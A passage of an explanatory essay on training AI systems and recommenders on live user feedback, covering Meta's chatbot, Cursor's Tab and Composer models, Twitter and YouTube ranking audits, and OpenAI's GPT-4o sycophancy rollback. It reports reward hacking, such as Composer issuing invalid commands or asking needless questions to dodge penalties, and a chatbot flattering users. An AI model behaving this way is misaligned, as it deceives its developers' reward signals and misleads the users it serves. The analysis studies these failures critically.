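Before training on hearts, Han and colleagues checked their reward model against ten other versions of the chatbot. They averaged the model's scores for each version on 10,000 prompts and compared the averages with the change in hearts that each version had produced in live tests. The correlation was 0.95, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. Training on the model still led to the farewells and the loss of helpfulness, even though such a high correlation seems like strong evidence that the model was safe to train on.

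None of the ten versions had been through training on hearts, so they gave little evidence about what such training would change. Suppose that for a film agent:

hearts per 1,000 evenings = 20 × share of good picks + 10 × share of evenings with a quick, warm goodbye

Ten ordinary versions of the agent make good picks on 40% to 60% of evenings, and each gives a quick goodbye on about 1%. Their hearts range from 8.1 to 12.1, almost entirely because their picks differ, so a reward model that predicts hearts well will appear to measure good picks. Training on hearts produces an agent that gives a quick goodbye every evening. It asks fewer questions, so its share of good picks drops from 60% to 50%, but its hearts rise from 12.1 to 20. A reward model that predicts hearts correctly would reward this change even though the picks got worse.

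Something similar seems to have happened with the chatbot. The reward model's average score rose by 18% for the version with a weight of 0.1 and by 33% for the version with a weight of 0.3. Actual hearts rose by 9.7% and 28%, so the model overestimated the gains but ranked the versions correctly. The weaker relationship was between hearts and usefulness, which the 0.95 correlation did not measure.

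Han and colleagues recommend using the score to block releases that would reduce hearts, alongside separate checks on helpfulness, factual accuracy and safety. This is sensible because a check before release puts much less optimization pressure on the score than thousands of training steps do. They also suggest counting predicted hearts only when a reply already scores well on helpfulness. In their experiment, each reward model had its own set of prompts, so a reply that scored well on hearts didn't also have to be helpful. Under the new rule, "bye" could earn credit when the user was leaving, but not when she had just said hello. The rule would still depend on the helpfulness model, which further training could also exploit.

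### Code suggestions and the option of silence

Cursor, which makes a code editor, has reported two cases of training on live users. Both reports describe the company's own product and lack the detail an outsider would need to check them.

*Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, 2025) describes a model that predicts a programmer's next edit. The programmer presses Tab to accept a suggestion or keeps typing to ignore it. The model handles over 400 million requests a day, which gives Cursor a great deal of feedback, but every wrong suggestion is a small interruption. Sometimes nobody could guess what the programmer will do next, and then the model should suggest nothing.

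The simplest version of the reward is 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for silence. If *p* is the probability that she accepts, the average reward for making a suggestion is:

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

A suggestion therefore has a higher expected reward than silence only when *p* is above 0.25. To require 40% confidence, Cursor could set the rewards to 0.6 and −0.4. This works like the act-or-ask rule, except that the alternative to acting is staying silent instead of asking a question. The reward Cursor actually uses is more complicated because it also depends on the size of the suggestion and whether it leads to further suggestions elsewhere in the code.

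GitHub Copilot, a rival product, reportedly used a separate small model that hid suggestions with a score below 15%. Cursor instead changed the suggesting model itself with a policy gradient method, which follows this formula:

∇J(θ) = E[R(s, a) ∇ log π(a|s)]

Here θ stands for the model's adjustable numbers, *J* is its average reward, and *R*(*s*, *a*) is the reward for action *a* in situation *s*. The term ∇ log π(a|s) is the direction in which to change θ to make that action more likely. If users accept 10% of suggestions in one kind of situation and 40% in another, suggestions earn −0.15 on average in the first and +0.15 in the second. Training then makes the model offer suggestions less often in the first and more often in the second, without requiring an explicit estimate of *p*.

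The formula averages over actions chosen by the current model, so data from the previous model no longer fit it exactly. Cursor therefore releases new versions throughout the day, taking 1.5 to 2 hours to release each one and collect its data. Exposure bias applies here too, because when the model shows no suggestion, Cursor gets no evidence about the one it might have shown.

The new model made 21% fewer suggestions, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher, so users accepted about the same number of suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), and the gain was mainly in fewer interruptions. For example, if users had accepted 300 of every 1,000 suggestions from the old model, they would accept about 303 of 790 from the new one, and rejections would fall from 700 to 487. Jain and colleagues don't say how long the comparison lasted or how much of the accepted code users kept. A model could also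 raise its acceptance rate by offering only short, obvious completions, which may be one reason the real reward takes size into account.

### Reward hacking by a coding agent

In March 2026, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues extended the method to Composer, Cursor's coding agent, which reads files, runs commands and edits code at a user's request (*Improving Composer through real-time RL*). They argue that a computer is much easier to simulate than the person using it, and that training on real responses avoids the errors of a simulated user. In each cycle, which takes about five hours, they collect billions of tokens (the pieces of text that a language model processes), turn users' responses into rewards, update the model and test it before release.

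In an A/B test of Composer 1.5, edits that stayed in the user's code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and the delay before a response fell by 10.3%. Whether an edit stays in the code is a better signal than whether the user accepted it, because the user has had time to find its faults. But the report omits the number of users, the length of the test and the margin of error, so the size of the gain is hard to judge.

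Cursor at first threw out training examples in which its Composer model had issued an invalid command to a tool. Composer then began to issue invalid commands on tasks where it was likely to fail, because those attempts could never earn a negative reward. Suppose success earns 1, failure earns −1, and the agent succeeds at a certain kind of task 30% of the time. A real attempt earns −0.4 on average and an invalid command earns 0, so training favours the invalid command. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid commands as failures.

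In the other, subtler case, part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, so Composer started to put off risky edits by asking for clarification, which carried no risk of a penalty. Cursor wants it to ask when a request is ambiguous, but the reward encouraged questions even when the request was clear. The share of responses with edits fell steeply until Cursor, which was monitoring how often Composer edited code, noticed the problem and changed the reward.

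Users tend to give hearts when a conversation ends, so the reward for Meta's chatbot discouraged questions, and it asked too few. Cursor's reward didn't penalize questions, and Composer asked too many. Neither reward measured whether an answer would help. A film agent rewarded when a viewer finishes a film could make the same mistake as Composer, asking her about her mood every night and never committing to a film.

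Jackson and colleagues accept that reward hacking is a bigger risk in live training, but they argue that it is less likely to go unnoticed, because people who are trying to get work done will object. They add that if the reward truly captures what users want, a higher reward means a better model by definition. That is correct, but the condition is hard to meet. Programmers often discover within the hour that code doesn't work, whereas a viewer may sit through a dull film and say nothing. Even with a checkable reward, Cursor's *Composer 2.5*, an account of a later model, reports unexpected reward hacking on tasks in which the agent had to rebuild a deleted feature and automatic tests supplied the reward.

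### What Twitter's ranking selected

In February 2023, Milli, Carroll and colleagues compared the engagement ranking on Twitter (now X) directly with what users said they wanted. They reported the results in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (2025). Smitha Milli had earlier helped devise the anchor method for Twitter notifications.

The 806 participants, recruited through an online work platform, installed a browser extension that recorded the first ten tweets Twitter's engagement ranking had chosen for them. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts each participant followed. Participants saw all the tweets in random order and, for each one, reported the author's emotions, their own emotions, and whether they wanted to be shown tweets like it. For political tweets, they also rated the tweet's leaning,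 its hostility to the other side, and how it made them feel about each side. The study audited Twitter's existing ranking and did not change anyone's feed or test a new ranking.

The table gives the difference between the engagement ranking and the most recent tweets in standard deviations, a measure of how much ratings normally vary:

| | All tweets | Political tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Anger the author expressed | +0.47 | +0.75 |
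| Anger the reader felt | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Wish to see tweets like it | +0.06 | −0.18 |

If the ratings followed a bell curve, the average tweet in the engagement ranking would be angrier than 68% of the most recent tweets (a difference of 0.47) and more welcome than 52% of them (a difference of 0.06). Twitter's experiments had found that the engagement ranking made people spend more time on the service. The ranking therefore increased use but hardly increased how much people wanted the tweets they saw. For political tweets, people preferred the chronological order.

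The engagement ranking also chose tweets that were more partisan and more hostile to the other side, by 0.24 standard deviations each. Readers felt worse about their political opponents after reading them (by 0.17) and slightly better about their own side (by 0.08). They also reported more happiness, anger, anxiety and sadness. Milli and colleagues had expected the ranking to increase happiness but reduce the other three, since a company wants its users to return.

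These are reactions to single tweets, and they may not last. Milli and colleagues cite a large study of Facebook and Instagram that found that the ranking had no significant effect on hostility between parties over periods of up to three months. The audit's participants were also younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general. And people may say they dislike angry politics only because that is the respectable answer, in which case their choices would be better evidence of what they want. The audit can't rule this out, but it does show that engagement and stated preference are different targets, and that an algorithm can do well on one but not the other.

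### Changing what the feed rewards

Milli and colleagues also used the same data to simulate another ranking. They scored each tweet 1 if the participant wanted to see more like it, 0 if the participant was indifferent and −1 if not, then kept the ten highest-scoring tweets of the roughly twenty. Compared with the engagement ranking, this selection contained less anger, sadness and anxiety, more happiness, and fewer partisan or hostile tweets.

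Most of the political improvement came from showing fewer tweets from political opponents. The new selection was less hostile towards the reader's own group, but about as hostile towards opponents as before, so a person could get a feed that was more pleasant but also more one-sided. When Milli and colleagues broke ties by choosing the less hostile tweet, hostility fell sharply without an increase in tweets from the reader's own side. Both selections drew on a small pool of tweets, about half of them picked by the engagement ranking, so neither result is much evidence about a platform that can search millions. Nobody used these feeds, so the exercise can't show whether people would have spent less time on them or come back less often.

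Northwestern University (2026) reports a later two-month trial that compared three feeds with real users: one based on engagement, one in chronological order, and one that ranked constructive posts higher and toxic posts and very frequent posters lower. The researchers analysed about 20 million posts and surveyed participants every week. The third feed reduced exposure to toxic content, and people enjoyed the platform as much as before. The trial was longer than most such tests, and asking people about their experience is a better check than counting clicks. However, unchanged enjoyment is a fairly modest result, and the third feed optimised the researchers' idea of a healthy conversation rather than each user's satisfaction.

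A ranking that uses engagement can also change which kinds of engagement count most. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, studied the X feeds of 715 American users in September and October 2024. Participants stated their own values, such as caring, tradition or security, and a language model identified the values that posts expressed. The researchers measured how closely the ordering of values in the posts matched the participants' own, on a scale from 1 (the same order) to −1 (the reverse).

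Posts from accounts that people followed matched their stated values moderately well (0.30), but the values that the ranking promoted among those posts were slightly opposed to theirs (−0.15). The mismatch was larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), and in a repeat of the study the Republican figure was slightly positive. People's choices of whom to follow therefore reflected their stated values better than the ranking did.

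Replies may be part of the reason. Posts that participants liked or reposted generally fitted their values, but posts they replied to hardly did, and for Democrats the relationship was slightly negative. People often reply to argue. Only about 7% of the recorded reactions were replies, but published code for the ranking gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. At that maximum weight, 7 replies would contribute 189 points and 93 likes would contribute 93, so the replies would make up about two-thirds of the total.

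In the anchor method's results for notifications, by contrast, a reply was the strongest sign that a user valued something. Both findings may be right, since people can value an argument that clashes with their values, and replying to a friend's notification is different from replying to a stranger. But a service that weighted replies heavily because they take effort would be assuming something that isn't true of some of its users. The evidence that replies cause the mismatch is thin. Epstein and colleagues had only 961 reactions from 149 people, which means about 65 replies, and they say that testing this explanation would require an experiment.

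### Ranking videos by predicted survey answers

The most direct way to put stated preferences into a live ranking is to ask users about single items and train a model on their answers, but answers are scarce. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (2026) describes the task as combining plentiful behavioural data with questionnaire answers that are sparse but directly reflect true satisfaction. This somewhat overstates the quality of survey answers, which have reliability problems, but they are at least users' own reports rather than inferences from behaviour.

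Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes how Facebook uses survey answers to rank short videos. After a video, Facebook asks a random sample of users, "To what extent does this video match your interests?" A small model learns to predict a good answer from the main system's existing predictions, such as the chance of a like, and from other features. Facebook can then estimate the answer for every video and user, including most users, who never see the question. The ranking modestly boosts videos with a high estimate and lowers those with a low one.

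When Facebook's earlier rule for recognising a person's interests identified a video as a good match, users agreed about 48% of the time. The rule found 45% of the videos that users considered a good match. The new model raised these figures to 63% and 66%. More than a third of its positive predictions were still wrong, which is a good reason to keep the boost modest.

In an A/B test with over ten million users, high survey ratings rose by 5.4%, low ratings fell by 6.84% and total engagement rose by 5.2%. Meta also reports better retention but gives no figure, and it doesn't say how long the test ran. The rise in ratings is the same kind of evidence as the extra hearts, because Meta used the same survey question to train and evaluate the model. The other results strengthen the case somewhat. A video ranking is also harder to exploit than a chatbot in one respect, since it can only select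 from existing videos and can't write its own "bye". However, video makers can learn what the ranking favours, and the test may have been too short to show their response.

In 2026 Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues, in *Retentive Relevance*, also at Meta, compared that question with two others. They collected between about 59,000 and 76,000 answers to each question across 18 countries. Then they tested whether the answer helped to predict if the person would come back and watch videos the next day, beyond what her past behaviour already showed:

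| Information used | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Behaviour only | 78.0% |
| Plus "To what extent does this video match your interests?" | 78.2% |
| Plus "Was this video worth your time?" | 78.0% |
| Plus how likely she is to return for more posts like this | 83.0% |

Of the three questions, only the one about returning significantly improved predictions of whether a viewer would return. People evidently know something about their own plans that their behaviour doesn't show. But the result weakens the argument that retention is a good stand-in for satisfaction. Asking whether a video was worth the viewer's time added nothing to the predictions, though that question is the closest of the three to what a recommender is supposed to achieve. The test covered only one video and one day, and satisfaction might matter more over months. Still, a viewer hooked on a series she regrets could truthfully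 say that the last episode wasn't worth her time and that she will be back tomorrow.

Bakhshi and colleagues built their live ranking on the question about returning. A model estimates the probability *p* that the user would give a positive answer. The ranking then adjusts a video's ordinary score as follows:

- if *p* is above 0.76, it adds a fixed bonus α
- if *p* is below 0.38, it subtracts β × (0.38 − *p*)
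- otherwise it changes nothing

The researchers set the upper limit so that about 80% of the videos given the bonus would deserve it, and the lower limit so that about 60% of demotions would be correct. Leaving videos between the two limits alone keeps uncertain predictions from affecting the order.

The A/B test lasted 14 days. Sessions per user rose by 0.030%, or about three extra sessions per 10,000, with a margin of error of 0.026. Likes rose by 0.169% and skips fell by 0.188%. Complaints changed more, with reports of bad content falling by 1.36% and "not interested" responses by 2.6%. The paper describes these as percentages in one place and percentage points in another, but the effect on return visits is tiny either way. The ranking seems to have been much better at removing videos that annoyed people than at bringing them back.

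Only a very large service could detect a change that small. If the standard deviation of sessions per user is about equal to the mean, a margin of error of 0.026% requires over 100 million people in each group, although adjusting for each person's past behaviour can reduce that number. If a film service with a million members ran the same test and found no difference, it would learn very little about whether its members were better off.

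Bakhshi and colleagues acknowledge that next-day visits and a two-week test don't establish value to users over a longer period. A service could test this by keeping a random group on the old ranking for a year and periodically asking both groups whether their time had been well spent. The service would have to keep those answers out of the training data, or the ranking would be optimised for the measure meant to check it.

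## What surveys and audits of user controls show

A service that trains its ranking on survey answers, as Meta did for Facebook's videos, needs people to answer the same question roughly the same way from one day to the next. Researchers can check this for film ratings by asking people to rate the same film twice.

### Rating the same film twice

When people rated the same films again later, their new ratings typically differed from their earlier ones by 0.56 to 0.82 stars. If both ratings are equally noisy, each one typically differs from the person's average rating for that film by about 0.4 to 0.6 stars, because the gap between two noisy ratings is typically √2 times the noise in one.

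A recommender can't predict random noise, so the noise sets a minimum for its measured error. Researchers call this minimum the magic barrier. Said and Bellogín (2018), in *Coherence and Inconsistencies in Rating Behavior*, derive it by splitting each rating into two parts:

r_ui = μ_ui + ε_ui

Here μ_ui is the average rating that user *u* would give film *i* over many occasions, and ε_ui is the difference between her rating this time and that average. Even if a recommender predicted every μ_ui exactly, its root-mean-square error would equal the square root of the average variance of ε_ui.

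The barrier can make a recommender's improvement look smaller than it is. Suppose ε is typically 0.6 stars and a recommender's estimate of μ is typically off by 0.5. Its measured error is √(0.36 + 0.25), or 0.78. If its developers cut the error in its estimate by 40%, to 0.3, the measured error falls by only 14%, to √(0.36 + 0.09), or 0.67.

Said and Bellogín estimated the barrier from a 2011 study in which 306 users of Moviepilot, a commercial film site, gave 6,299 new ratings to films they had already rated. For each film, they averaged the user's two ratings and squared the distance from that average. With only two ratings, this gives half the true variance on average. Ratings of 7 and 8, for example, yield 0.25, while the standard correction for small samples yields 0.5. The estimated barrier is therefore probably too low by a factor of about 1.4.

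The model also counts predictable variation as noise, such as the viewer's higher ratings for slow dramas at weekends. So the barrier limits recommenders that ignore the circumstances of a rating, and better information about those circumstances can lower it.

Said and Bellogín found that users whose ratings varied widely within a genre also tended to contradict themselves when they rated a film again (the correlation was about 0.4). On a scale of 0 to 100, one recommender's error was 11.8 for the most coherent tenth of users, those whose ratings varied least within a genre. In a separate comparison, the error for all users was 28.6. However, someone who gives every film a 7 would look perfectly coherent and be easy to predict, but a recommender would learn almost nothing about her taste from those ratings.

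Inconsistent ratings also make it hard to compare recommenders. In *The Magic Barrier Revisited* (2017), the same recommender could come out best or worst of three, depending on which round of the same users' ratings the researchers scored it against. *Probabilistic Perspectives on Collecting Human Uncertainty in Predictive Data Mining* (2017) estimates that every user would have to rate the same item at least 1,000 times to measure a recommender's true error accurately. Fewer repeats can still help. Amatriain, Pujol and colleagues (2009) improved recommenders' accuracy considerably by asking users to re-rate items and using the answers to clean the data. They considered it impractical to repeat every rating, so they studied how much a service could gain by repeating some of them.

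### From a few answers to everyone

Platforms usually survey a small random sample of users. This gives surveys an advantage over counts of clicks or button presses, most of which often come from a few very active users. Five of the seven platforms at the workshop behind *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* said they already used surveys about individual items.

Even when a service chooses whom to survey at random, the people who answer are not a random sample. Suppose a film service asks 1,000 viewers about last night's film, and half of them enjoyed it. If 20% of the satisfied viewers answer and 5% of the others do, the service gets 100 good answers and 25 bad ones, or 80% favourable. Asking ten times as many people would produce the same 80% with a smaller margin of error.

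In *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos* (2023), Liu, Wu and Resnick surveyed 300 American adults about YouTube's buttons and kept the 274 who passed three attention checks. Young people were overrepresented, so the researchers weighted eight age and gender groups by their share of adult YouTube users in the United States. This corrects the age balance, but it assumes that people who join paid survey panels use YouTube much like others of the same age and gender.

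To use survey answers in ranking, a platform trains a model to predict what everyone else would have answered. One platform at the workshop reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and actual answers. If both follow a bell curve, this model would put two randomly chosen videos in the right order about 56% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It is more useful for picking from a large collection. The tenth of videos with the highest predictions would get answers averaging about 0.35 standard deviations above the mean. Several platforms also found that one model could work well for some subjects or users and badly for others, so they might need extra surveys about politics, for example, even if they had plenty about cats.

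Part of the weakness may come from people answering inconsistently. If their answers to a repeated question correlate at 0.5 with their earlier ones, even a model that perfectly predicted each person's average answer would have a correlation of only about 0.71 with the answers people give on any one occasion.

### The effect of wording

Workshop participants often got different results from asking users whether a post angered them and asking whether it would anger people in general. They also had trouble getting answers below 4 on a five-point scale. A tolerable film and an excellent one can both be worth the user's time, so asking whether something was worth their time doesn't separate the two. YouTube dealt with this by offering mostly favourable options, from "not good" up to "absolutely outstanding".

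Platforms also test different survey wordings until the answers match their existing measures of quality. This can improve a vague question, but it can also let a company use a survey to justify a decision it has already made. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* acknowledges that a platform can search for an innocuous question that supports a controversial change. Former Facebook employees have claimed that the company chose to ask whether posts were "good for the world" because the answers correlated with its measures of misinformation.

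### Short-term engagement and retention

Workshop participants agreed that ranking by predicted engagement keeps people on a service. In 2020 experiments, users given a roughly chronological feed spent 20% less time on Facebook and 10% less on Instagram over three months. These comparisons don't isolate the effect of predicting engagement, because the ordinary rankings also used many other factors, including measures of quality.

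A quality measure scores an item the same way for every viewer, for instance by how likely it is to be spam. Participants generally believed that many such measures increase retention, but the gain can take months to appear. When YouTube lowered the ranking of videos it classified as trashy or tabloid-style, watch time was down by 0.5% after three weeks. After three months, watch time had recovered and was higher than in a comparison group. Facebook removed some quality measures from the ranking for a random group of users. After a month, these users were seeing about 0.4% more posts, but after two years they were less active than other users.

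According to the workshop, tests used to decide whether to launch a feature typically run for one or two weeks. A test that short would probably have favoured the wrong version in both cases, even for a company that cared only about long-run use.

Platforms also found other signals useful. An internal Facebook study found that comments that attracted a politically mixed audience were usually higher quality than those that appealed to one side. Facebook also trained a model on sparse negative feedback, such as clicks on the X in the corner of a post. Using the model in ranking raised scores on the "worth your time" survey by 3.3% and cut viral inflammatory content by 8–10%. Much of this evidence comes from leaked company documents or participants' own accounts, so outsiders can't easily check it.

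Evidence that survey answers improve retention was weaker. Several platforms said that at least one of their survey models correlated with long-term retention, but the workshop's organisers knew of no clear public evidence. Bakhshi and colleagues' 2026 trial at Meta has since provided some, although the gain was tiny.

People's overall satisfaction is even harder to change. In 2018 Facebook reorganised its ranking around "meaningful social interactions", which increased the number of people reporting the highest satisfaction by 0.5%. A survey of 100,000 people found no difference in general well-being. Effects on such broad measures are typically below 0.05 standard deviations. An experiment needs about 6,300 answers in each group for an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.05, and about 157,000 for an effect of 0.01. A small average effect can also conceal a larger one on a minority, since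 a 1% change overall might be a 10% change for one user in ten.

### What people watch and what they regret

Companies have found that people engage with things they say they dislike. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, wrote that people engage more with content the closer it comes to the limit of what the company allows, even when they later tell Facebook they don't like it. An internal analysis in 2020 found that users were less likely to call Facebook's most widely seen posts good for the world and more likely to call them bad for it. However, a user could enjoy a post and still call it bad for the world.

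Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, used a browser extension called RegretsReporter to let volunteers report YouTube videos they regretted watching. It published findings from 37,380 users' data in July 2021. Volunteers were 40% more likely to regret a recommended video than one they had searched for, the Daily Dot reported. The rate of regret was also 60% higher in countries where English is not a primary language.

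The comparison between recommendations and searches is relative, so it doesn't show how common regret is. For example, if volunteers regretted 10 in every 10,000 videos they searched for, they would regret 14 in every 10,000 recommended ones. Even a good recommender would likely produce some gap, because people search for things they already want. People who install a tool for reporting regrets are also unlikely to be typical viewers.

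Volunteers most often regretted videos that contained misinformation, violence, hate speech or scams. Kleinberg and colleagues' model covers a different kind of regret, in which a viewer watches four harmless episodes too many. Someone might never think of reporting the fourth episode, because they regret only how late they watched it.

### Mozilla's test of YouTube's buttons

Mozilla then investigated what happens when people tell YouTube what they don't want. For *Does This Button Work?*, Ricks and McCrosky (2022) used a new version of the extension, which added a "Stop Recommending" button to YouTube videos. According to Mozilla's *Quantitative study*, the extension randomly assigned each participant to one of six groups. In four groups, pressing the button sent YouTube a signal that differed by group: "Dislike", "Not interested", "Don't recommend channel" or "Remove from watch history".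 The fifth group had a placebo button that did nothing, and the sixth had no extra button.

The experiment ran from December 2021 to June 2022 with 22,722 participants. Of these, 6,147 rejected at least one video, averaging about five each. Mozilla counted a later recommendation as bad if it was similar to a video the same person had rejected. Research assistants judged 44,434 of the 163 million pairs of videos, and a model trained on their judgements classified the rest.

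Mozilla reported that even YouTube's best button, "Don't recommend channel", prevented only 43% of bad recommendations. In one example, a user removed a video about what happened to the bones of a grandmother who ate cookie dough for lunch every week. Over the next three months, YouTube recommended dozens of similar medical stories, including one about a man who drank glow sticks.

Mozilla also surveyed more than 2,700 participants, whose answers were more mixed than its conclusion that people feel the controls don't change their recommendations at all. According to TechRadar's *Study suggests YouTube's dislike button isn't doing what you want it to*, 39.3% noticed no change, 27.6% said the unwanted videos stopped, and 23% had mixed results, often because the videos went away and then came back.

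YouTube's spokesperson, Elena Hernandez, told MIT Technology Review (2022) that the controls deliberately don't filter out whole topics or viewpoints, because doing so could create echo chambers. She also said that Mozilla had not accounted for how YouTube's systems work. Tubefilter (2022) noted that the participants had chosen to install the extension and that Firefox competes with Google's Chrome browser. The random assignment makes the comparison between buttons fair despite the unusual sample, but the percentages might differ for other users.

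YouTube's concern about echo chambers is reasonable for political news, but much less convincing for videos of glow sticks or medical mishaps, since seeing fewer of those doesn't narrow anyone's view of the world. The reply does identify a real ambiguity, because a person who rejects one video may be objecting to that video, its maker or its whole subject. Mozilla partly concedes this, accepting that one press of a button should not necessarily suppress a topic forever.

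### An audit with simulated accounts

Liu, Wu and Resnick removed that ambiguity by using automated accounts that wanted to get rid of a particular topic. In August 2022, each account watched 40 videos on one of four political or religious topics. It then tried a single method of removing the topic, up to 40 times in a row. The researchers recorded the first ten recommendations on the homepage and beside a video before and after. The results for the homepage were very different from Mozilla's:

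| Button | Bad recommendations prevented (real users) | Fall in the topic's share of the homepage (simulated accounts) |
|---|---|---|
| Don't recommend channel | 43% | 49% |
| Remove from watch history | 29% | 77% |
| Dislike | 12% | 30–45% |
| Not interested | 11% | 88% |

The lower figure for "Dislike" is for disliking newly recommended videos, and the higher one is for videos the account had already watched. Each test of a button on a topic used only five accounts, which gave 50 homepage recommendations, so smaller differences between the buttons could be due to chance. But "Not interested" significantly reduced recommendations on all four topics.

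How the simulated accounts used the button probably explains much of the gap. They pressed it repeatedly and did nothing else, whereas Mozilla's volunteers rejected about five videos each over several months and kept watching whatever they liked. If a volunteer rejected one medical story and clicked on the next, YouTube had conflicting evidence. The simulated audit also took its final measurements right after the presses, so it couldn't detect topics that came back a month later.

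Where the recommendations appeared also matters. None of the methods significantly reduced the topic in the recommendations beside a video, which Mozilla's data included. If half of a user's recommendations appeared beside videos, a button that removed 88% of a topic from the homepage and nothing elsewhere would remove only 44% overall.

After the simulated accounts used "Don't recommend channel," they saw almost nothing from the channels they had rejected, but they still got the same topic from other channels. Similarly, a film viewer who blocks one director because she dislikes the genre would still get that genre from other directors.

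### How many people use the controls

A control that works can't help people who don't know about it. In Liu, Wu and Resnick's survey, 94% of respondents knew about the "Dislike" button, but only 56% knew about "Not interested" and 35% about "Don't recommend channel". Among respondents who had received unwanted recommendations, about 80% of those who knew about "Not interested" or "Don't recommend channel" had used that button to get rid of them, compared with 38% of those who knew about "Dislike".

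Users rated "Don't recommend channel" the most effective, at 4.1 out of 5, followed by removing videos from the watch history at 3.8 and "Not interested" at 3.4. Liu, Wu and Resnick note that rating the channel button above "Not interested" contradicts their audit. But the ratings match Mozilla's experiment, where the channel button and removing videos from the watch history also came first and second. Users' impressions come from ordinary, occasional use, which Mozilla's experiment resembles more closely than the audit does.

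Most platforms at the 2024 workshop reported that only a few per cent of their users actively use ranking controls other than following accounts. One had increased participation as much as tenfold, using methods such as prompts and more visible buttons. Defaults matter even more. An internal Meta document from 2021 reported that 0.72% of people hid the number of likes on posts when they had to turn the setting on, while 35% kept the number hidden when the setting was already on. Neither figure is a good measure of how many people want likes hidden, because the result depended so heavily on the default.

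Platforms also have to account for people who use controls to influence what others see, for example by reporting an opponent's posts. Some limit how much one person's reports count, which protects the ranking but also gives honest complaints less weight.

### Asking in plain language

Unlike a button press, a written request can include the reason for it. A viewer could ask for "fewer films about illness, but keep the hospital comedies", which no combination of YouTube's four buttons can express. Participants in the 2024 workshop speculated that language models would make such requests possible, but doubted that people who seldom press a button would write whole sentences. They also thought it would be hard to give the model enough information about every item.

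In 2025 and 2026 some services began to offer controls that let people state in plain language what they want to see, including Instagram's "Your Algorithm" and Threads' "Dear Algo". These requests may not take full effect. In Li and colleagues' simulation of editable profiles, some users still received recommendations on topics they had deleted.

Before-and-after figures from real users could easily overstate how well such a control works. Suppose people who ask for less true crime see 40% less of it in the following month. Some of them have also decided to stop clicking on it, which would have changed the ranking anyway. A placebo group like Mozilla's, whose requests have no effect on the ranking, would separate the two effects. If that group sees 25% less true crime, then for every 100 true crime videos people used to see, they would see 75 without the control and 60 with it, so the control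 itself reduces the number by 20%.

A film agent that talks to its viewer every evening can ask her what she wants, so it depends less on her finding a menu. It still has to decide how long to follow her answer. "Nothing bleak" might be a permanent rule or apply only to the week of a funeral. If the agent drops the request too early, bleak films will keep coming back, as rejected videos did for Mozilla's volunteers. If it never drops the request, she may go years without seeing a kind of film she used to love. The agent could avoid both problems by showing her the requests it is still following and occasionally asking whether they still apply.

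## Incidents and usage records from deployed systems

In April 2025 OpenAI added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes to the rewards it used to train ChatGPT, and it had to withdraw the resulting model within days.

### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then one of the models behind ChatGPT, on 25 April and began to withdraw it on 28 April because the chatbot had become too eager to please, a tendency AI researchers call sycophancy. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

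OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains ChatGPT on several reward signals, including whether a reply is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The April update added a reward based on users' votes, along with changes to the chatbot's memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

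Changes that each pass testing alone can fail when combined. Suppose the main reward scores an honest reply 0.20 points higher than a flattering one, and each of three changes adds 0.08 points to the flattering reply. With one change, the honest reply still leads by 0.12 points, and with two, by 0.04. With all three, the flattering reply leads by 0.04 points, so training pushes the model towards it.

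Before the release, OpenAI ran automatic tests, asked experienced staff to talk to the model, and gave it to a small number of users in an A/B test. The automatic tests generally looked good, and the users seemed to like the model. Some of the staff said it felt slightly off, but they were more worried about its tone and style and didn't name sycophancy as the problem. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but its release process had no test for it. The company gave the test results more weight than the staff's impressions and released the model.

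The A/B test was poor evidence on this point because it measured votes, side-by-side preferences and usage. A model trained partly on votes should do well on votes, just as Meta's chatbot received more hearts after training on hearts. The testers' impressions were more independent because the new reward came from users, not testers.

After the release, OpenAI monitored usage and feedback for two days before deciding that the behaviour was unacceptable. It changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday night and began restoring the old version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. The error doesn't seem to fit Christiano's low-stakes definition, even though OpenAI could undo the update quickly, because a user who had acted on bad advice over the weekend couldn't undo the consequences in the same way. If one in 100,000 of ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users did something rash, that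 would be 5,000 people.

OpenAI's explanations changed slightly over the following days. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback. OpenAI promised to weigh long-term satisfaction heavily and to let users choose between several default personalities. The fuller account focused on how OpenAI decides whether to release a model. The company promised to treat problems with personality and other behaviour as grounds for blocking a release, even when A/B tests look good. It also promised to test for sycophancy, to add a trial phase for volunteers in some cases, and to announce even subtle changes.

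The second set of promises is easier to keep because a company can decide to listen to its testers. To reward long-term satisfaction, OpenAI would have to measure it, and neither account explains how.

It is also unclear how much of the problem came from the votes. OpenAI thinks user feedback likely amplified the shift, but it doesn't report training a version without the new reward. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI employee whose reaction appears in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, argued that using thumbs-up data at all is risky because he doesn't think anyone understands all the ways it can go wrong. OpenAI defended the signal by saying that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, which is a better argument for using thumbs-down votes than thumbs-up votes. But a thumbs-down can also mislead if the user is punishing an honest answer she didn't want to hear.

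### Facebook's reaction weights

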